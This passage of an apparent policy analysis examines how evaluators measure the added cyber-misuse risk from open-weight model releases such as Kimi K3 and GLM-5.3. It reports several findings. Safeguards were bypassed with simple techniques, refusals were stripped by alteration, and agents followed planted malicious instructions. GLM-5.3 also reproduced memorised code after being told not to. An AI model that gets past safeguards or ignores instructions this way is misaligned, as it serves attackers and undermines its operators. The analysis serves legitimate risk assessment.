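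The assessor should leave these refusals in the results for the safeguarded model, but the test tasks are stand-ins for real attacks. If a filter blocks a harmless simulation more often than it would block a disguised real attack, the combination without M will score too low, and M's margin will be too large. If a task looks so innocent that the filter never reacts, the combination without M will score too high, and M's margin will be too small.

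A tester may also break a provider's terms of use and lose the account partway through the test. Asking for permission solves that problem, but the provider may then exempt the tester from its filters, which changes the tool being tested. Assessors need a written agreement that lets them test the product as customers get it, and the published result should state which filters were on.

### Choosing the "best" combination

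Assessors can't try every prompt, scaffold and division of work, so the best combination they find gives only a lower bound on what the best possible one can do. As in the gpt-oss comparison, uneven effort between the two sides distorts the margin. A developer who wants a small margin has an incentive to work harder on the combination without M. An independent team could build the combination without M, with the same budget and deadline as the developer's team has for the combination with M.

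The best combination also depends on the attacker's budget. In Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' test, someone with $2,000 would do best with Codex alone, and only someone with about $5,500 could run the sharing system. AISI's cost estimates for its network runs ranged from $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro to about $85 for Claude Opus, with GLM-5.2 at $46. At a fixed budget, a weaker model with many attempts may beat a stronger one with few. Assessors should therefore compare combinations at several stated budgets.

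### From test results to harm

A success rate on a simulated task is not an estimate of harm. As Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) put it in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output. SaferAI has done the most detailed work on the rest of the calculation. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. For each one,

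yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each necessary step, given success at the earlier steps. The researchers estimate every factor for a baseline of negligible AI use, then ask how each would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.

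Tools can be complements because an attack's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose an attack has three steps with chances of 80%, 25% and 25%, so 5% of attempts succeed. One tool doubles the chance at the second step, and another doubles it at the third. Either tool alone raises the success rate by 5 percentage points, to 10%, but adding it when the attacker already has the other raises the rate by 10 points, to 20%. Murray and colleagues make the same point in their earlier methodology paper, that a capability below the level of concern may not stay there when combined with another.

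In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with the AI systems of late 2025 than in the baseline. It rose most for phishing by amateurs, and fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the fall partly to a belief that current AI tools would hinder such attackers, and partly to their method, in which language models simulating experts produced most of the estimates and tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline had.

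Nine human experts made estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. They estimated much larger increases than the language models did, in places by more than a factor of ten. This disagreement is serious, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. A check of the baseline estimates was more encouraging. The researchers planted three false values among twelve probabilities sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three.

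The SaferAI models only partly account for combinations of tools. Their late-2025 capability level pairs Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on Cybench with an OpenAI agent's result on another benchmark, so it assumes an attacker with the best of each, though nobody ran the two systems together. Each factor also depends on only one benchmark, because the number of estimates multiplies with every benchmark added. The ransomware scenario has ten factors and five levels of difficulty, which requires 50 estimates per expert. Using two benchmarks per factor would require 250, and three would require 1,250. Testing whole combinations could replace some of this guesswork, because the results would already include the effect of using the tools together.

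The test result would still replace only one of the four factors, and M may also lead to more attempts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) includes these extra attempts when it estimates the harm from a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. It treats them as a fraction of existing attacks, so its estimate depends on how much harm attackers already do, and it repeats the calculation for existing harm of $100 billion, $500 billion and $1 trillion a year. It also warns that the number of attacks may come to depend on AI capability instead of the number of attackers, which would make its estimates too low.

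Other simplifications exaggerate the harm. AISI's networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an agent that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended company. Murray and colleagues did not model how defenders would respond, and they assumed that attackers had full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities. They suggest multiplying their estimate by the probability that an attacker gets that access, an adjustment that matters more as safeguards improve. That probability is close to 1 for a downloaded open-weight model but could be much lower for a closed one.

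Researchers can eventually check these estimates against real statistics. Murray and colleagues say that if a risk model predicts ten times as much damage but yearly harm figures don't change, researchers should review the model. This check could work for fraud and ransomware because they happen constantly, although victims often don't disclose attacks.

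## What published release assessments compared against

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (RAND, May 2026), Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. They argue that existing evaluation practices, which mostly suit closed models, miss risk factors that come with open weights. They propose "proportional evaluation", which has four criteria (PE1 to PE4), to cover those factors. Only one of the 37 families met all four, and most met none.

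The review is evidence about how well developers' tests suit open weights. A model family that met none of its criteria may still have published safety tests. The review stops in April 2026, before GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out.

Assessments of individual models show which baselines people use in practice. Meta, OpenAI, Reflection AI and Z.ai compared their own releases with a baseline, and outsiders have assessed several Chinese models. CAISI evaluated three DeepSeek models, and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarised the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI then covered a newer model in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and worked with its British counterpart, UK AISI, on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic tested GLM-5.3.

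| Release and assessor | Date | Compared with | How the assessor set up the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, by Meta | 2024 | Internet search alone | Llama 3 had web search, scientific papers and software for running code |
| gpt-oss, by OpenAI | August 2025 | DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen open models, and the closed o3 | OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the open rivals |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, by CAISI | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Opus 4 and the open gpt-oss | 19 public and private benchmarks |
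| GLM-5.2, by CAISI | July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open DeepSeek V4 Pro | Closed models ran without their services' filters, and GLM-5.2 ran as downloaded |
| Kimi K3, by UK AISI and CAISI | July 2026 | Leading US closed models and the open GLM-5.2 | Closed models ran without their services' filters |
| GLM-5.3, by Z.ai | August 2026 | GLM-5.2, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Z.ai reported the scores itself |
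| GLM-5.3, by Anthropic | September 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, and the open GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 as released and with its refusals weakened |
| Beam, by Reflection AI | 2026 | The open Kimi K3 | A trial of 20 people |

Readers can't rank these releases by added risk, because some assessments measured the gain over search and others the gain over a frontier closed model. The assessments also describe the attacker in different amounts of detail. OpenAI described a skilled team with a seven-figure computing budget. It also warned that small increases could add up. The Kimi K3 assessment describes no particular attacker, only a model that starts with access to a network.

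### CAISI's comparisons with American models

CAISI's instructions explain much about its baselines. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and CAISI's tasks include assessing the state of international competition. When NIST announced the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates".

In CAISI's tests, the best US model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. This shows which model was ahead, but to find V3.1's marginal risk, an assessor would ask what it added for people who already had R1-0528 and gpt-oss. CAISI tested all three of these models, so it could probably have made that comparison.

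The same evaluation found that, with a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the US reference models responded to 8%. Suppose a US model can solve 60% of an attacker's tasks and a DeepSeek model 40%, and that these response rates apply to every task. The attacker then completes about 5% of the tasks with the US model (0.6 × 0.08) and 38% with the DeepSeek model (0.4 × 0.94). The 60% and 40% are invented, and a persistent attacker would get the US model to answer more than 8% of requests. Still, a difference in refusals can easily matter more to an attacker than a moderate lead in capability.

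CAISI also found that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. This vulnerability is a danger to businesses that use R1-0528, but it has little bearing on what an attacker gains by downloading the model. An assessor should therefore exclude it from the marginal-risk figure for misuse.

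Later evaluations focused largely on how far models lagged behind the frontier. In November 2025 CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable model from a Chinese developer at its release. DeepSeek V4 Pro took that place in April 2026 and trailed the US frontier by about eight months, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported. CAISI then found GLM-5.2, released in June, comparable to GPT-5.2 from December 2025 in overall capability and to Opus 4.6 from February 2026 in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall and four months behind in cybersecurity, where misuse worries people most. The four-month lag is at the short end of AISI's estimate of four to seven months.

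CAISI's charts of capability over time come closest in these assessments to a running total. They use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, so that models tested on different tasks can share one scale. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model with a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, would have odds of 10 to 9, or a 53% chance, after such a gain.

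The charts, however, separate models by country, while marginal risk depends on whether a model is open or closed. The two groupings nearly match as long as Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. If an American company released an open-weight model that led the field, the US trend line would show an ordinary step and not the change in what attackers can download. CAISI could fix this by adding a third line for the best open-weight model from any country.

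### How CAISI set up its GLM-5.2 tests

CAISI noted that Z.ai had reported no results for GLM-5.2 on benchmarks of cyber capability, agent security or safeguards. CAISI published outside test results in those areas three to four weeks after the weights came out.

CAISI downloaded the weights and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, using the compressed version that Z.ai seems to serve. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check the set-up. It also used a prompt format that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and the mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. A formatting instruction can therefore change a score by as much as some of the margins that assessors report.

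For the capability tests, CAISI turned off the filters around the closed models but tested every model, including GLM-5.2, only with its trained refusals intact. This probably made little difference in cybersecurity, because GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. It refused most openly malicious requests but not the tasks that resembled ordinary security work, so a refusal rate measured only on openly malicious requests would have made the model look much safer than it was.

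CAISI measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models tested but much more often than the US ones. CAISI did not score whether the answers were correct, so this result can't show what the model adds beyond search or older open models.

The cyber scores are in percentages:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
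|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | Not available | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and gives credit for each stage a model reaches towards a complete attack. CTF-Archive consists of 285 difficult hacking challenges, on which GLM-5.2 scores 31 points below the best closed model but about 7 above DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose score CAISI estimated from part of the set. The ExploitBench results include no open-weight comparison, so they show how far GLM-5.2 trails closed models at building exploits but not how much it improves on earlier open-weight models.

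*deepseek v4 thinks different* reports one practitioner's benchmark, in which V4 Pro added little to open-weight performance by itself but a material amount when combined with the older GLM-5.1.

### Kimi K3 with a different baseline

The Kimi K3 assessment is the easiest to rework, because UK AISI and CAISI published results for both a closed and an open baseline. The agencies released it on 23 July 2026, early enough to inform a decision, since Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Moonshot has since published them, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

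The agencies' first finding was that Kimi K3 performs significantly below the most recent frontier models in cybersecurity. On a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5. On ExploitBench, K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in any of 41 tasks, while the best models achieved it in 20 on average.

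Now give the attacker GLM-5.2 in place of the US models:

| Baseline | Best result without K3 | Best result with K3 | What K3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| US closed models without service filters, simulated network | Step 28.5 | Step 28.5 | 0 steps |
| GLM-5.2, simulated network | Step 11 | Step 17 | 6 steps |
| GLM-5.2, ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | 8 points |

The table assumes that the attacker uses whichever model is better and gains nothing from using both. If the two models together could do more than K3 alone, K3 would add more than the last two rows show.

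An assessor would report that releasing K3 adds nothing on this network if the baseline includes closed models at full capability, but that it gets attackers from step 11 to step 17 if the baseline includes only open-weight models. The public versions of the US models have their filters on, so the attacker in the first row is mostly hypothetical.

The missing comparison is with a closed model as customers get it. Let c be the average step that an attacker reaches with such a model before its safeguards stop the attempt. Then

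what K3 adds = 17 − the larger of 11 and c

as long as c is below 17, and nothing if c is 17 or more. If the safeguards stop the attacker before step 11, K3 adds the full 6 steps. If they let the attacker reach step 15, it adds 2. CAISI had already run customer versions of closed models in its GLM-5.2 assessment, counting how many messages each exchanged before it started to refuse or its filters cut in. The same procedure on the simulated network would give c.

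Two uncertainties affect the size of the margin but probably not its direction. First, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in this assessment but 21.4% in CAISI's earlier one. K3 adds 8 points to the higher score and almost 11 to the lower, so the measurement of the older model alone changes the margin by a third. Second, there were few runs. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate were 10% and attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of at least one success. The strongest closed models completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts.

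K3 led open-weight models for about a month before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which built complete exploits in Anthropic's tests where K3 built none. Under the earlier method, which counts a release as bringing a capability forward, K3's release would account for only about a month of extra harm.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios, the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, customers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's coding products and API, and vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai then published the weights of the 320-billion-parameter model under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

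Z.ai said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the weights, so tests of the service during the two weeks would overstate the protection that remained afterwards, unless Z.ai repeated them on the model alone.

*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher as saying that, to their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. Concordia AI wrote its risk framework with Z.ai, so this is praise from a partner, but the delay itself is documented.

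Z.ai also published cyber scores for GLM-5.3, which it had not done for GLM-5.2. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* compares the model with an older Z.ai model, and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* compares it with Mythos 5.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
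| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.3 matches Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of finding flaws but scores 24 points lower on a test of exploiting them, so the claim that it "rivals Mythos 5" is true only of the first test. It scores 7 points higher than GLM-5.2 on the first test and 30 points higher on the second. On a third test, ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks within a six-hour limit, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2.

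GLM-5.2 is the developer's previous model, and by August it was no longer the best open-weight baseline. Against Kimi K3, which scored 32% on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3's margin falls from 30 points to about 22. The scores come from different testers, but their results for GLM-5.2 are almost identical (24% and 24.4%), so the comparison works as a rough estimate. The margin over the strongest existing open model is still very large, and Z.ai's own figures are enough to show that the release was not a minor addition.

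Z.ai also worked with Chinese security teams to look for flaws in open-source software. It reported 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, 1,097 of them medium or high severity. Only 53 were public at the time of the announcement, and Z.ai was still notifying the affected projects about the rest. Two weeks is a short time to repair that many flaws, and anyone who downloaded the weights could then use the same model to look for the ones not yet fixed.

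### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

On 17 September CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3, which it called the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and put about four months behind the leading US systems. Anthropic published its tests on 29 September. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors", but acknowledged that defenders could benefit from the same capabilities.

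In the main capability result, GLM-5.3 nearly tied with Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders in April. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. The gap is 1.5 percentage points, but if the attempts were independent, the data would fit anything from a 6-point lead for Mythos Preview to a 3-point lead for GLM-5.3. This is compatible with Z.ai's figures, which put GLM-5.3 well behind Mythos 5, because Mythos 5 is a newer model and Z.ai's scores probably include partial progress, while Anthropic's count only finished attacks.

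On a second, internal test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4%, Mythos Preview at 6%, and GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 at none. The difference between four successes and none could easily be chance (p is about 0.12), so the ExploitBench result is much stronger evidence.

Anthropic's data can be reworked in the same way as the Kimi K3 results. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0% in these tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. For an attacker who relied on those models, GLM-5.3 raised the rate of complete exploits from 0% to 12%. UK AISI and CAISI, which don't sell models, had also found no complete success for K3 on the same benchmark, which supports its 0% score. GLM-5.3 would add almost nothing for an attacker assumed to have unrestricted access to Mythos Preview, but hardly any attacker had that access.

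For an attacker with an ordinary Claude account, the marginal risk depends on the safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. This also supports a large margin over closed services. But simple techniques make a weak baseline, and state-linked groups have found ways to use Claude, so a more persistent attacker would probably have got more from Claude than these tests suggest.

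Anthropic also weakened the refusals in its own copy of GLM-5.3. Tom's Hardware reported that the released model refused about as often as Anthropic's models did, but that the altered copy refused only 6% of requests and an altered copy of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash refused 14%. The altered model could still do most of its normal tasks. An assessor who tested only the released model would have concluded that its safeguards matched a closed model's.

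Some of Anthropic's most striking results have no comparison group. In one, GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack after eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. This is evidence of capability, but to show marginal risk, the same researchers would have to attempt the job with Kimi K3 or with ordinary tools and record the difference in time and cost.

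Anthropic competes with Z.ai, sells closed models, and has campaigned for mandatory testing of capable models. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic was also considering a stock market listing, and argued that its findings on refusals were unsurprising because altered open models are common on Hugging Face. Z.ai's own scores and CAISI's assessment also support the finding that GLM-5.3 is strong, so readers don't have to take a competitor's word for it. The claim about Claude's safeguards still depends on trusting Anthropic's tests of its own product.

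Irregular, an AI security research firm, got a somewhat lower estimate of GLM-5.3's capabilities. The model completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate, slightly different assessment. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks. In other tests it repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, which is a reason to check how it achieved its scores on public benchmarks.

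Tom's Hardware also objected that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes enormous computing power. This limits what ordinary users can do at home. Saxe had already answered a version of this objection in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, after the release of GLM-5.2. He expects criminals to run near-frontier open models and sell access to them, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. If he is right, assessors would have to include these illicit services in the baseline for every later release.
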